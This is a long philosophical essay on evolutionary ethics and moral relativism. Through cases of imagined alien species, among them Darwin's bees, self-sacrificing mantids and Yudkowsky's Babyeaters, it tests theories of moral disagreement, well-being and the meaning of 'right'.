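One of those philosophers, Richard Joyce, sides with Cobbe against Darwin. In a passage that Lillehammer quotes, Joyce finds it unclear why Darwin thinks that a moral sense shaped by the history of the British Empire should produce true or justified opinions. He also asks whether Darwin thinks the bee-creatures would be irrational to kill their brothers.

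Lillehammer restates the argument roughly as follows. Suppose killing one's brother is wrong, and would still be wrong if everybody came to think otherwise. If humans had evolved like bees, they would have seen nothing wrong with it. Evolution is therefore an unreliable source of true moral beliefs, and people have no reason to be confident in their own unless they can trace them to a better source.

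Cobbe thought she had a better source in God. She and Joyce largely agree that if Darwin's account of conscience is correct, we have reason to doubt our moral beliefs. Cobbe rejected the account because she trusted her conscience, while Joyce accepts an evolutionary account and therefore doubts the beliefs.

Darwin need not accept the argument's first step, that the bees would be mistaken. By his standard, a bee who believes she ought to kill her brother may well be right, and if so, evolution has not misled her. Lillehammer thinks Darwin would approve of much of the bees' morality and would not call them irrational. But this defense of evolution's reliability brings back the problem of infanticide, because if the bees are right by this standard, the parents may be right too.

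### From the hive to Andromeda

In the 1970s, sociobiologists, who study social behaviour as a product of evolution, took up the question again. One of their leaders, the entomologist Edward O. Wilson, imagined an insect civilisation in some detail. He began with the anthropologist George P. Murdock's list of customs that human cultures have in common. Wilson thought few if any of these customs were inevitable results of intelligence or social life, and he called human nature "just one hodgepodge out of many conceivable".

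Wilson's insects are more intelligent than people and have a more complex society. Their customs include antennal rites, cannibalism, mutual regurgitation and obeisance to the queen. They lack marriage, property rights, personal names and joking, which are all on Murdock's list. They also practise "drone control", so brothers are probably treated no better than in Darwin's hive.

However, more than half of the insects' customs are also on the human list, including law, education, hospitality and gift-giving. Wilson made the insects up, so the overlap isn't evidence of what real aliens would be like. But it suggests that he found it hard to picture a civilisation without such things, even while arguing that few of them were inevitable. Both lists include ethics, which fits Darwin's expectation that clever social animals would all have a conscience but might use it very differently. Both also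 include population policy, although Wilson doesn't say whether the insects' policy is mild or harsh.

Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse extended Darwin's example by describing aliens who consider cannibalism and parricide highly moral. They thought that humans might have held such views too if human ancestors had not been two-legged, meat-eating apes of the savanna. Humans would then have felt "inwardly certain" that the behaviour was natural and correct.

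Ruse and Wilson's conclusion was more relativist than Darwin's. Darwin could judge bees and humans by the same standard, the good of the community, even if it required different acts of them. Ruse and Wilson think a species' moral premises can be understood only as mechanisms adaptive for that species. They also see no evidence that any one set of premises would best help every civilised species to survive, whatever its form or planet.

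They thought individuals still weren't free to choose a code for themselves, because the inherited rules are relative to the species, not the individual. A drone who thought his own death unjust could appeal to the hive's other values, but not to any principle outside the hive.

Ruse and Wilson support the possibility of such aliens mainly by saying that they are easy to conceive. They add that many animals do some of these things "with gusto", but those animals have no moral beliefs about what they do. The animal examples therefore leave open whether a species could discuss its conduct as humans do and still think parricide admirable.

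Ruse had put the question more bluntly a year earlier in *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* (1985), an essay on alien science as well as alien morality. In *Evolution and Morality*, Ruse (1984) attributes basic reasoning to natural selection. Would-be ancestors who believed that two and two make five left fewer descendants than those who believed they make four, as did those who saw no connection between fire and burns. Since fire would presumably hurt Andromedans too, this account implies that they would share some simple arithmetic and some grasp of cause and effect with humans.

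It also implies that they would have some kind of moral sense, as long as they lived in groups and depended on one another's help. Ruse argues that if people worked out the likely return on every favour, they would need far more powerful brains and waste a lot of time. Believing in objective standards that everyone ought to obey is more efficient. He calls objective morality "a kind of collective illusion" that people need in order to function socially. Andromedans who faced a similar problem might well have a similar illusion.

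Andromedans could have very different rules about sex. In *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics* (1994, first published in 1989), Ruse argues that sex helps keep human couples together, which matters because children need so much care, preferably from both parents. If young Andromedans could look after themselves from birth, their parents would not need to stay together for this reason, and natural selection might have given Andromedans quite different feelings about sex. They might then see nothing wrong with rape.

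Ruse's scepticism applies on Earth too. If objective morality is an illusion, rape is not objectively wrong anywhere, although humans may be unable to stop believing that it is. Ruse also says in the 1994 essay that Darwinism points to "an essential relativism about morality", so he combines scepticism with relativism, as he had when writing with Wilson.

Cobbe would probably have asked what happens to the victim. If an Andromedan objects to being forced and suffers from it, the act violates the principle of benevolence there as it does on Earth, even if other Andromedans approve. If Andromedans are built so that nobody is ever unwilling or hurt, the act does not violate that principle, so Andromedans who accept it have not reversed the principle. Ruse has no principle outside both species to appeal to, so on his view the victim's suffering makes the act wrong for Andromedans only if they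 have evolved to care about it.

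## Do the mantids reject human values or apply them to a different life?

Humans also honour people who die for others. Towns put up statues to soldiers who shielded their comrades, and newspapers praise parents who ran into burning houses for their children. Churches remember martyrs, many of whom saved nobody and died for refusing to renounce their faith. A mantid visitor might reasonably conclude that humans already understand the rite. Cobbe would have wanted to know whether the mantids had reversed a moral principle or only lived in conditions where the same principle requires different actions. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked the same question about human cultures.

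### Is it the same act?

Two societies can share all their ultimate values and still judge a practice differently because their circumstances or factual beliefs differ. Rachels and Rachels (2019), in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, imagine a hungry people who refuse to eat cows because they believe that human souls pass into cows after death. Beef-eaters agree that nobody should eat their grandmother, but they don't believe that a cow might be her.

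Their main example of different circumstances comes from the Arctic peoples whom outsiders called Eskimos. The explorer Knud Rasmussen met a woman who had borne 20 children and killed 10 of them at birth, and her neighbours attached no stigma to it. Rachels and Rachels explain that food was scarce, that mothers nursed each child for four years or more, and that a travelling mother could carry only one baby. Families killed girls more often because men did the hunting and many hunters died young. Rachels and Rachels conclude that these parents' values were "much like our own".

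Scarcity alone doesn't establish that, since parents who cared little for babies might have behaved the same way. The fact that adoption was common is better evidence. An earlier edition of *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* adds that childless couples were especially happy to take a baby whom others could not feed. If parents gave a child away when somebody else could rear it, they presumably wanted the child to live.

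In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker asked whether people who judge a practice differently have the same practice in mind. Ragsdale's *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism* gives Duncker's example of lending money at interest. In biblical times people borrowed because they were desperate, so charging them interest was exploitation. Under capitalism people borrow to make a profit, and interest gives the lender a share of it. Duncker thought that the meaning of lending had changed, while people's judgment of exploitation had stayed the same.

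By the same reasoning, a son who kills his father to inherit the farm does something very different from a son who kills his father because their band must move on and the father would otherwise freeze alone. Beliefs can also change what the killing means. If people think that everyone keeps the body they die with forever, a son might kill his father at sixty, while the father is still strong, as a kindness.

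The philosopher Richard Brandt agreed that such beliefs could explain a lot, but he thought people might believe the same things about an act and still judge it differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes his search for such a case among the Hopi in the American southwest. Hopi children sometimes tied birds to strings and played with them so roughly that few lived long, and an informant told Brandt that nobody objected. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that animals feel no pain or that the birds would be rewarded in an afterlife, but the Hopi he spoke to held neither belief. He concluded in 1954 that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude".

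The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams objects that an act takes its meaning from its culture, so an outsider can never be sure that two cultures are judging the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that, if so, anthropology could not support the claim that cultures fundamentally agree either.

Duncker's approach has a related weakness. If the meaning of an act includes how people regard it, every difference in values becomes a difference in meaning, and no evidence could show otherwise. When a mantid calls the rite a gift and a human calls it a killing, both words already include a moral judgment. A fair comparison has to describe the rite in terms both species can check: who dies, whether he agreed, who benefits and what would have happened otherwise.

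### The substitute-food test

Brandt could not change the Hopi's circumstances to see whether their attitude changed too. With an imaginary species, it is easy.

Suppose six in ten mantid young survive if their mother gets no extra food, and nine in ten survive if she eats either their father or the chemists' paste. Suppose too that mantid doctors lengthen males' lives, so that a male who walks away can expect forty more years instead of five. These changes bring the mantids closer to human circumstances, in which a mother has other things to eat and a father usually has decades ahead of him. If mantids and humans disagree only because they live differently, the disagreement should now shrink.

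In the provisioning version the rite should fade, and a father could now spend forty years feeding and teaching his children. Later generations might honour the males who died before the paste existed, much as people honour parents who went without food in a famine, while forbidding anyone to copy them. They would have found the kind of milder solution Sidgwick expected of a superior bee.

If the mantids value the rite for its own sake, they would keep it even if males lived longer. They might even become more attached to it, because a male who gives up forty years of life sacrifices more than one who gives up five.

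Psychologists use similar reasoning to find out what people ultimately want. In an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive painful electric shocks and could offer to take her place. If they wanted only to end their own discomfort at watching, leaving would work as well as helping. Among students who felt little empathy for her, 64% offered to help when they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 18% did when they could leave. Among students who felt a lot of empathy, 82% offered when they had to stay and 91% when they could leave. Being able to leave did not make these students less willing to help, so relief was probably not their goal.

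The experiment also shows how a substitute can fail to settle the matter. The empathetic students may have expected to keep thinking about Elaine at home, so leaving would have brought them no relief. A later experiment suggests that this expectation played little part. The encyclopedia adds that some people may help to follow a moral principle rather than because they care about the person.

The paste test has the same limits. Some mantids may keep the rite because they suspect that the paste lacks a nutrient found only in a father's flesh, a factual belief that a trial with enough clutches could correct. Others may keep it because it reassures females that males are serious, or because it brings two families together. For them the rite is still a means to something else, and the paste replaces only one of its uses. The test needs more substitutes, such as an expensive public vow or an annual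 feast. The mantids value the rite for its own sake only if they would keep it even when substitutes served all its purposes equally well.

A value can be described so generally that nearly every moral disagreement disappears. If a male says that the rite expresses devotion to his mate, a human may answer that humans value devotion too, but almost everyone approves of devotion. It is more useful to ask whether he would accept a wedding ring as just as good. If he would, the two species share a value and express it differently. If he says that devotion without the death is not what he admires, they differ over the value itself.

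### How observers could misread the result

Suppose that a human anthropologist visits a century after the chemists invented the paste. On the usual day the male lies down and recites the old words about giving himself. The female touches her jaws to his neck without harming him, and then he eats lunch with everyone else. The mantids gave up the male's death as soon as they could and kept a symbol of it, perhaps out of respect for their ancestors. An anthropologist who had only a transcript of the speeches would wrongly report that they still value the death for its own sake.

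In another town the males still die. These mantids may hold the ultimate value, or most of them may privately think the paste has made the rite pointless but go along with it because each supposes that the others believe in it, and no male wants to be the first the neighbours shun. The anthropologist would learn more from a secret ballot than from watching the rite.

She could also miss an ultimate value that the mantids hold. If males lose their nerve once they have forty years to look forward to, the rite may die out even though everyone still admires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism lists weakness of will and self-deception among the reasons even an objective observer may struggle to identify a society's values.

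Human customs that have outlived their original use are just as hard to interpret. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen studied attitudes to violence among white Americans in the South, many of whose ancestors had been herders in remote parts of Britain. Thieves can easily drive off a herd, so where there were no police it helped a herder to have a reputation for answering any insult with force. In one study the researchers sent employers letters from an invented job applicant. In some letters he admitted killing a man who had boasted of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to a fight. Southern employers answered these letters more sympathetically than northern ones, but the region made no difference when he instead admitted stealing a car.

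Herding has nearly disappeared from the South and the region now has police, but the attitude has survived. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry infers that northerners and southerners might still disagree if both knew all the relevant facts. That is plausible, but child-rearing and permissive laws also help sustain the attitude, so southerners may not have had the time or the occasion to drop it. Critics also argue that the two groups differ only in how strongly they disapprove of violence after an insult. The mantid case avoids some of this uncertainty because it stipulates that the mantids have already thought the rite over.

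### Do willing males benefit?

A male's willingness doesn't show that the rite is good for him. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade may think he ought to without thinking he will be better off. But the males' consent still seems to matter, and a defender of the rite will point out that they want to take part. The usual objection is that people can learn to want whatever their situation allows. Philosophers call preferences shaped by limited options or upbringing *adaptive preferences*.

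Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, took the title of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox doesn't choose to change his mind, unlike someone who deliberately trains himself to be content with what he has. Elster suggests checking whether a person who wants to do something is equally free to do it or not do it. If he is, his desire can't come from a lack of alternatives.

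The philosopher Martha Nussbaum worries that habit and upbringing, as well as necessity, can lead people to accept deprivation. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes severely malnourished women in a dry region of southern India who seemed to feel no anger about their condition until a government programme taught them to see it differently. Their earlier lack of anger was poor evidence that they were doing well.

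In the provisioning version, a male who used to say that he went gladly is relieved when the paste arrives, so he may have been making the best of a bad situation. In the for-its-own-sake version, males still want the rite when they have a good alternative, so they are not much like the fox.

Nussbaum's worry is harder to answer, partly because no male who goes through with the rite survives to help bring up the boys. The only old males are those who never mated and those who ran, and the ones who ran are outcasts. A boy therefore hears about the rite mainly from females, who benefit from it and never have to die in it, and he has probably never met a respected father enjoying his old age. Rachels and Rachels report that some girls look forward to excision, the cutting of the female genitals, as their entry into adult life, while others desperately resist it. If a girl knows of no other way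 to become a woman, her eagerness is weak evidence that excision is good for her.

However, humans also learn from others what to want, including careers and long retirements. If upbringing alone discredited a preference, we would have to dismiss nearly all of them. A fairer test would be to let some boys grow up in a town where old fathers are common and well liked, and see how many still choose the rite. Those who did would understand what they want about as well as most humans do.

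They might still be wrong about what is good for them, and here the theories of well-being disagree.

Hedonists think that a life is good for someone to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Suppose that an ordinary year is worth 10 units of pleasure to a male, and that the pride and excitement of the ceremony are worth 50. If he has forty years left, he gives up 400 units to gain 50. If his neighbours would shun him for leaving, and this made each year worth minus 2, leaving would bring him minus 80, and the rite would be better for him by 130. But he would then benefit from dying only because his neighbours would make his life miserable, which is a weak reason to favour the rite.

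On a desire-based theory, a person does well when he gets what he wants. The male wants the rite more than anything, so it seems to be good for him. But the philosopher Mark Overvold pointed out in 1980 that if whatever someone most wants is best for him, nobody can knowingly sacrifice himself. The mantids would then be wrong to call the rite a sacrifice.

To fix this problem, desire theorists often count only desires about the person's own life. In the provisioning version, the male's strongest desire is about his children, so he gives up his own good for theirs. In the for-its-own-sake version, he wants his own life to end this way, so fulfilling that desire contributes to his own good. He would also lose whatever else he wanted from the next forty years, but he may have ranked the rite above all of it. A desire theorist therefore has more reason to think the rite is good for the male in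 the for-its-own-sake version, which humans find stranger, provided that his desire isn't the product of a bad upbringing.

Objective-list theorists think that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want them. Forty years would give a male far more of most of these. The rite might count as an achievement, but it would have to be exceptionally valuable to outweigh the other goods he would miss.

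Nussbaum's list of what a just society should secure begins with being able to live a life of normal length. She wants people to have a real opportunity to do so but leaves them free not to take it. By that standard, the shunning may be a bigger problem than the rite. Her list is for humans, though, and applying it to mantids would require a separate argument.

### The male who refuses

The mantids described so far all agree with one another, but they would presumably argue among themselves, as people in every human society do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism reports the complaint that anthropologists have treated each culture as if it had a single outlook, when most contain many dissenting voices.

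A male who runs away in a panic on the morning of the rite and is ashamed afterwards agrees with his neighbours about what he ought to have done. But another male might leave and not be ashamed. He knows everything his neighbours know, has thought about it for years, and considers it a waste to die when nobody needs the food.

If such a male is possible, mantid biology and careful thought together don't determine what a mantid will value, and it is unclear what "the values of the species" are. One refuser in a million might not matter much, but if 40% of males thought as he does, saying that mantids value the rite would be like saying that humans favour the death penalty. A species relativist could go by the majority, but then a male's duty to die could disappear because a few other mantids changed their minds. She could instead count only the males, since they are the ones who die, but she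 would need a reason for leaving out half the species.

Rachels and Rachels point out that if a society's code determines what is right, a reformer can ask the society only to live up to its own ideals. The refuser can make part of his case this way. He might say that mantids love their children and that a living father could teach them for forty years. But he also thinks the ideal of the gift is mistaken, and if his society's code determines what is right, he cannot be right about that as long as his society holds the ideal.

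There may be more refusers than a visitor would notice. In 1994 Fauziya Kassindja, aged 17, fled Togo to escape excision and asked for asylum in the United States. Her father had opposed the custom, and Rachels and Rachels say he could defy it because he was wealthy. People who object to a custom but lack the means to defy it or flee may seem to a visitor to agree with it. The same could be true of many mantids who turn up on the day.

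### What they would still disagree about

Once the paste is available, mantids in the provisioning version and humans both want the father to live and the children to eat. They may still disagree about the past. Before the paste, a father's death saved three more young in every ten, and the mantids thought he owed it to the young. Many humans would call a father who died for his young heroic but would not shame one who stayed alive.

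That difference could be fairly small by human standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study in which rural Maya people in Chiapas, Mexico, did not judge harming someone to be worse than letting the same harm happen. Urban Maya nearby and Western internet users did. A mantid who reasoned like the rural Maya might think a father who walked away and let his young starve was as bad as one who killed them.

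If the mantids value the rite for its own sake, a disagreement about ultimate values remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) calls a moral disagreement radical if it would persist in ideal circumstances, where nobody lacked evidence or reasoned badly. A realist might suspect that this one would not persist, because females gain from the rite and self-interest has affected the mantids' judgment. One way to check is to ask the females whether they would owe the same gift if males laid the eggs. If they sincerely say yes, self-interest is probably not the explanation.

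The realist could try other explanations, such as too little systematic reflection, but philosophers don't agree on which influences count as faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore calls confident estimates of how much human disagreement is radical premature. The mantids' disagreement with humans is radical only because the case stipulates that they have made no such mistakes. The disagreement is also narrower than it first seems from the rite. Both species admire those who die to save others, and humans have sometimes admired people whose deaths saved no one. They still disagree about whether a male owes his life to a practice that no longer feeds anybody. Most humans, like the male who left, would say that he doesn't.

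## Would humans and mantids disagree, or mean different things by "right"?

A human visitor tells her mantid host that it isn't right for a male to die in a rite that feeds nobody. The host, who values the rite for its own sake, replies that it is right. They seem to contradict each other, but they are talking through an interpreter, who may have chosen the wrong English word for a mantid one. An American who says that footballs are pointed and an Englishman who says that they are round can both be correct, because they have different games in mind. If the argument about the rite is like that, it is a translation problem rather than a moral disagreement.

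### What gives a moral word its meaning

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, proposed that moral words get their reference in the same way as scientific words. Long before anyone had heard of hydrogen, people who talked about water were talking about H2O, even if their theories about it were false, because H2O was what they drank, washed in and taught their children to recognise. Roughly, on Boyd's theory, a word refers to a property if causal processes tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. These processes include using rough methods to recognise examples, passing on mostly true beliefs and deferring to experts. When such processes exist, Boyd says the property regulates the use of the word.

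On Boyd's theory, two communities can define a word differently and still refer to the same property. This gives realists an answer to the common objection that cultures' ideas of goodness differ too much for them all to be talking about one thing. Boyd describes health as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together and sustain one another, and he thinks people learn which properties belong in it through research rather than from a dictionary. If goodness is similar, people can make discoveries about it too, and whole societies can be wrong about it.

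But on the same theory, what a moral word refers to depends on what has regulated its use, and something different may have regulated the use of the mantid word.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the 1970s the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H2O" and a local says "No, it isn't", both are right about the liquid they call water. They would have no reason to keep arguing once they learned that the two liquids are different.

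Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a moral version in 1991. *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (Horgan and Timmons 1996) summarises it and presents a similar argument using Martians. People on Moral Twin Earth also use the words "good" and "right" to decide how to act, but a different property regulates these words there. On Earth, the property fits a consequentialist theory, which judges acts by their results. On Moral Twin Earth, it fits a deontological theory, which includes duties that hold even when breaking them would have better results.

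With mantids instead of Twin Earthlings, the argument goes like this:

1. According to Boyd's theory, a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use.
2. One property regulates the human word "right", and a different property regulates the mantid word that the interpreter translates as "right".
3. So the two words refer to different properties, and the visitor and her host may both be speaking truly.
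4. But the visitor and her host really do disagree.
5. So moral words don't get their reference in the way Boyd's theory describes.

Horgan and Timmons support the claim that the disagreement is real by asking us to imagine humans and Martians meeting, learning each other's languages and trading. They think the two species would surely translate each other's moral words and argue about morality. Visitors to Putnam's Twin Earth can clear up their confusion over water by learning that the word refers to a different substance there, but a human who has just watched a male mantid die is unlikely to feel that the dispute is only about what words mean.

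Horgan and Timmons call a theory of meaning chauvinistic if it ties a word so closely to one group's usage that it treats real disagreements as misunderstandings. They think Boyd's theory could do this even among humans. Putnam thought his colleague Robert Nozick was badly wrong to oppose all government spending on welfare, and Nozick thought Putnam was insensitive to individual rights. Both were well informed and had thought about the issue for years. If their moral standards differed so much that different properties regulated their moral words, Boyd's theory would imply that their dispute was a misunderstanding.

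A defender of Boyd could reply that the same property regulates both the human and mantid words, perhaps something like the flourishing of creatures and their young, and that the mantids are wrong about the rite. That is plausible in the provisioning version, but less so where they value the rite for its own sake. On Boyd's theory, people's beliefs about whatever regulates their words tend to become more accurate. The mantids have had every chance to notice that the rite no longer helps anybody flourish, and they still call it right, which suggests that flourishing did not regulate their word.

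### Is the sense of disagreement reliable?

*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers think the objection is fatal to any theory it applies to, although the paper itself tries to defend Boyd's theory. One reply is to distrust the intuition behind the objection. Jorn Sonderholm tried to debunk that intuition in a 2013 article, and Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. In their 1996 paper, Horgan and Timmons treat such intuitions as fallible evidence, like a speaker's sense of which sentences are grammatical, which linguists rely on but sometimes overrule.

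There is some reason to be suspicious of the mantid case, because anyone who describes it in English has already translated the mantids' word as "right" before asking whether that translation is correct. If the description left the word untranslated, readers might be less sure that the host was contradicting her visitor.

In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) give an example in which the intuition disappears. Suppose people from another world call an action "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and say that doing what is "obligatory" helps with fat loss and muscle gain. We would conclude that they were talking about fitness, so the intuition depends on how people use the word. The mantids use their word to praise, blame and shame, and to decide what to do with their lives, so it looks much more like a moral word.

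Elliott and Isserow's main reply is that people can really disagree even if their words differ in meaning. They imagine a man who says it is fine to torture conscious beings for fun, but whose word "conscious" means "able to speak". He and his horrified listener have slightly misunderstood each other, but they still disagree, because he thinks it is fine to torture conscious beings that can talk and she doesn't. Similarly, the visitor and her host could each say something true using their own word for "right" and still have conflicting beliefs about what a male has most reason to do.

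This preserves the disagreement only if humans and mantids mean the same thing by "reason". Elliott and Isserow argue that nobody needs moral concepts to think about reasons, since even a society of purely self-interested people could weigh one reason against another. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the mantid word for a reason refers to what the human word does. If it doesn't, humans and mantids are again using words with different meanings, not disagreeing.

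### Could the word's job fix its reference?

Another reply is that a moral word's role determines what it refers to. Mantids use their word to decide what to do and to justify criticizing those who don't do it, as humans do with "right". If every word with this role must refer to the same property, then the visitor and her host contradict each other, and at least one of them is wrong.

It is hard to explain how the job could pick out a property. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, discusses the philosopher R. M. Hare's attempt to derive a form of consequentialism from three features he attributed to moral judgments: they prescribe actions, apply equally to all similar cases and override other considerations. If he succeeded, mantids who use their own word must judge the rite by its results. Now that the paste is available, a male loses forty years without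 any child eating better, so the rite would be hard to defend unless mantids gained a great deal of satisfaction from it.

But a mantid can apparently accept all three features without becoming a consequentialist. She prescribes the rite, applies the prescription to every male in the same position, and thinks it overrides his other plans. Eklund adds that if a moral word's role is specific enough to determine which property the word refers to, we can imagine a species whose words have a slightly different role and guide its members' lives just as firmly. A less specific role may not determine any property. Horgan and Timmons point out that truisms such as "right acts express equal concern and respect" are compatible with many moral theories. A mantid could say that the rite shows respect for everyone concerned, including the male.

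### Disagreeing about what to do

The philosopher Allan Gibbard explained moral disagreement without assuming that the two sides refer to the same property. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he held that judging that an act is the thing to do means planning to do it, rather than describing it. People can plan even for situations they will never face, such as being Julius Caesar at the Rubicon. Two people disagree in plan if they plan incompatible acts for the same situation.

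Suppose a male asks two friends, a human and a mantid, what he should do tomorrow. The human says he should leave and the mantid says he should go through with the rite. Even if their words for "should" refer to different properties, he can't follow both pieces of advice. Their disagreement isn't just a clash of interests, since they may have nothing to gain from his choice. Interests can also clash without disagreement, as when two people both want the last slice of cake but agree about who ought to have it.

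Whether the human and the male mantid disagree in plan depends on how she imagines his situation. If she asks what to do if she were a mantid with his upbringing and convictions, she may conclude that she should go through with the rite. She then agrees with him, although she would never do it as herself. If she would plan to leave even with his convictions, she disagrees. On Gibbard's account, then, humans and mantids can really disagree, but a human who finds the rite appalling doesn't necessarily disagree with the mantid.

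### Rival concepts of "ought"

In *Choosing Normative Concepts* (2017), Eklund asks whether there could be a concept that guides action just as "ought" does but applies to different acts. He marks such rival concepts with a star. If the mantids have one, it may be true that a male ought to leave and also true that he ought-star to stay. Neither species would then be mistaken, because each would know a different truth and act on it.

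In a review of Eklund's book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, McPherson uses a character called Bad Guy to explain the problem. We tell Bad Guy that he ought not to have done something. He answers, correctly, that he did what he ought-star to have done, and he can match every criticism we make of him with one of us. Eklund uses McPherson's phrase "alarming symmetry" for this.

Asking which concept we should use doesn't settle the matter, because "should" is one of the concepts in question. We ought to act on what we ought to do, but we also ought-star to act on what we ought-star to do. If a human says that there are better reasons to use "ought", the mantids can reply that there are better-star reasons-star to use their concept. A purely factual test doesn't help much, because it no longer asks which concept we should use. For example, a mantid can accept that one concept leads to longer lives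 and still wonder why that should decide the matter.

This is mainly a problem for those Eklund calls ardent realists, who think that reality favours some ways of acting. A less ambitious realist can accept that there are facts about what a male ought to do and facts about what he ought-star to do, without claiming that reality favours acting on one set over the other. Eklund says this may be his own view.

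The philosopher Camil Golub thinks ordinary moral argument can break the symmetry. If the two concepts really compete, we can argue that our claims are true and the other community's are false. Eklund replies that this doesn't explain why ours would be the true ones. The mantids could also make a moral case for their claims. McPherson is less pessimistic than Eklund about an answer that appeals to the properties themselves. On that answer, human concepts might pick out something genuinely normative and the rival concepts might not. McPherson complains that Eklund rejects this in a single paragraph.

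A practical question may remain, because a male who accepts that he ought to leave and ought-star to stay has to do one or the other. Eklund notes that some philosophers treat "what to do" as a question one answers by deciding rather than by discovering another fact. This resembles Gibbard's view of planning, and it explains why something seems unsettled even when all the facts are known. But it doesn't give an ardent realist what she wanted, because reality doesn't favour either decision.

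### Pebble-sorters and Babyeaters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, invented two alien species that raise the same problem. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), one species cares passionately about making heaps of the correct size. Their great leader Biko declared a heap of 91 pebbles correct, and his followers made many more like it. Over several centuries, the best-educated sorters came to feel that 91 was incorrect, and they scattered all the heaps of that size, including Biko's original.

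The correct heaps are the ones with a prime number of pebbles, which the reader can see but the sorters have never quite worked out. Since 91 is 7 times 13, Biko was wrong by the standard they had always followed. The sorters can therefore make mistakes and correct them. A human who knows some arithmetic could advise them on large heaps, but she wouldn't start caring about heaps herself.

The Babyeaters are more like the mantids. In *The Baby-Eating Aliens* (2009), the first part of the story "Three Worlds Collide", a human crew meets crystalline aliens who may have a hundred children each and eat nearly all of them. Their ancestors kept the tribe's young in a shared pen and could not feed them all, so the tribe did better if the adults ate most of them. It punished parents who spared their own. Honour, friendship and loyalty later evolved from the emotions behind this practice, and the Babyeaters'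 word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

Once they had the technology, the Babyeaters could have changed themselves to have only one child at a time. They refused because they regarded the killing as a holy sacrifice. This was in effect the same choice as turning down the mantids' paste. But the mantid male agrees to die, whereas the Babyeaters' children, who can talk, protest and scream as their parents eat them.

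Yudkowsky set out the theory behind these stories in a series of essays in 2008. He thinks "right" names a fixed standard, rather as "prime" does. The standard is made up of the things humans care about, such as life, happiness, fairness and freedom, as humans would understand them after correcting their errors. Evolution explains why humans care about this standard. A sorter, who cares about primes instead, could learn what humans mean by "right", agree that saving a child is right, and go back to her heaps. She would understand rightness but not be moved by it. On this view, the mantid host isn't mistaken about rightness either, because her word refers to something else.

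Yudkowsky distinguishes this view from relativism, though it gives humans one standard and mantids another. A relativist would tell a mantid male that the rite is right for him, whereas Yudkowsky would say that it isn't right on any planet. Rightness also doesn't change when people change. If a drug made every human enjoy killing, killing would still be wrong, just as 91 would still be divisible by 7 if Biko's followers had ruled forever, because "wrong" as we now use it refers to the standard we have now.

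Horgan and Timmons distinguish two kinds of relativism. In standard relativism, people share a concept but apply it relative to different standards, as when citizens of two countries disagree about whether "the national president" is a crook. Yudkowsky avoids this kind because he doesn't think the meaning of "right" leaves each species to supply its own standard. In conceptual relativism, the two groups' words differ so much in meaning that neither can translate the other's. His view is close to this. A mantid could make his argument about her own word, saying that the rite would remain right in her sense even if a drug made every mantid squeamish. Yudkowsky can agree with her and deny that it matters, since humans don't worry that they might be missing something about heaps.

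This is easier to accept for the sorters than for the Babyeaters. "Correct" motivates the sorters, but otherwise it has little in common with "right". The Babyeaters use their word much more as humans use "good". When the human ship doesn't attack them, they send a message that the crew's program translates as "you have not kicked us therefore you eat babies". The literal translation is baffling, but the message makes sense if the last clause means "therefore you are good". "Good" is therefore the better translation, and under it humans and Babyeaters seem to disagree about what is good.

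Yudkowsky's view also depends on humans sharing a moral standard. If Putnam and Nozick would still have disagreed after correcting all their errors, they may have meant different things by "right", even though both were American professors.

### Argument or bargaining

In Yudkowsky's story, a crew member wonders whether humans could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The ship's Confessor, who watches over the crew's sanity, answers, "I don't believe that's how it works."

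Some arguments would work whichever of these theories is true. A human can show a mantid that the paste feeds the young as well as a father does, or that the rite conflicts with something else she values. The Babyeaters changed in this way. They used to exterminate any group that held a wrong belief, until they accepted that people can make reasonable mistakes from too little data. They then killed everyone who rejected the scientific method, and had no more wars.

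The theories differ over what humans and mantids can do once they agree about the facts and both are consistent. If their words for "right" refer to different things, and they have no further question to disagree about, the visitor can say that the rite isn't right and her host can agree that it isn't, in the human sense. The visitor could offer a trade, such as human medicine for a law protecting males who leave. Both species might welcome the deal, but neither would have learned anything about what a male owes, and the mantids might repeal the law as soon as they no longer needed the medicine.

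If the two words refer to the same property, the visitor can try to show that her host is wrong about it, but she must allow that she may be wrong herself. Even if they don't, Gibbard's account leaves room for argument. The visitor could describe what a man does with forty years of old age, and the host could explain why the males value the rite. Either might change her mind about what to do in a male's place. They might still disagree, but neither would have to offer the other anything in return for changing her mind.

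## Could the same act be right for one species and wrong for another?

If what is right depends on the species, the visitor and her host might mean the same thing by "right" and both be correct about the rite. Even Cobbe accepted that it does in one sense, since a single principle can require different acts of creatures that live differently. In *What Is Moral Relativism?*, Harman (1978) gives the example of a driver in England who ought to keep left and a driver in France who ought to keep right, because the same principle requires both to follow local law and custom.

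A relativist claims something stronger. On Harman's definition, there must be a moral demand D and two agents, A and B, such that:

1. D applies to A.
2. D does not apply to B.
3. Some other moral demands do apply to B.
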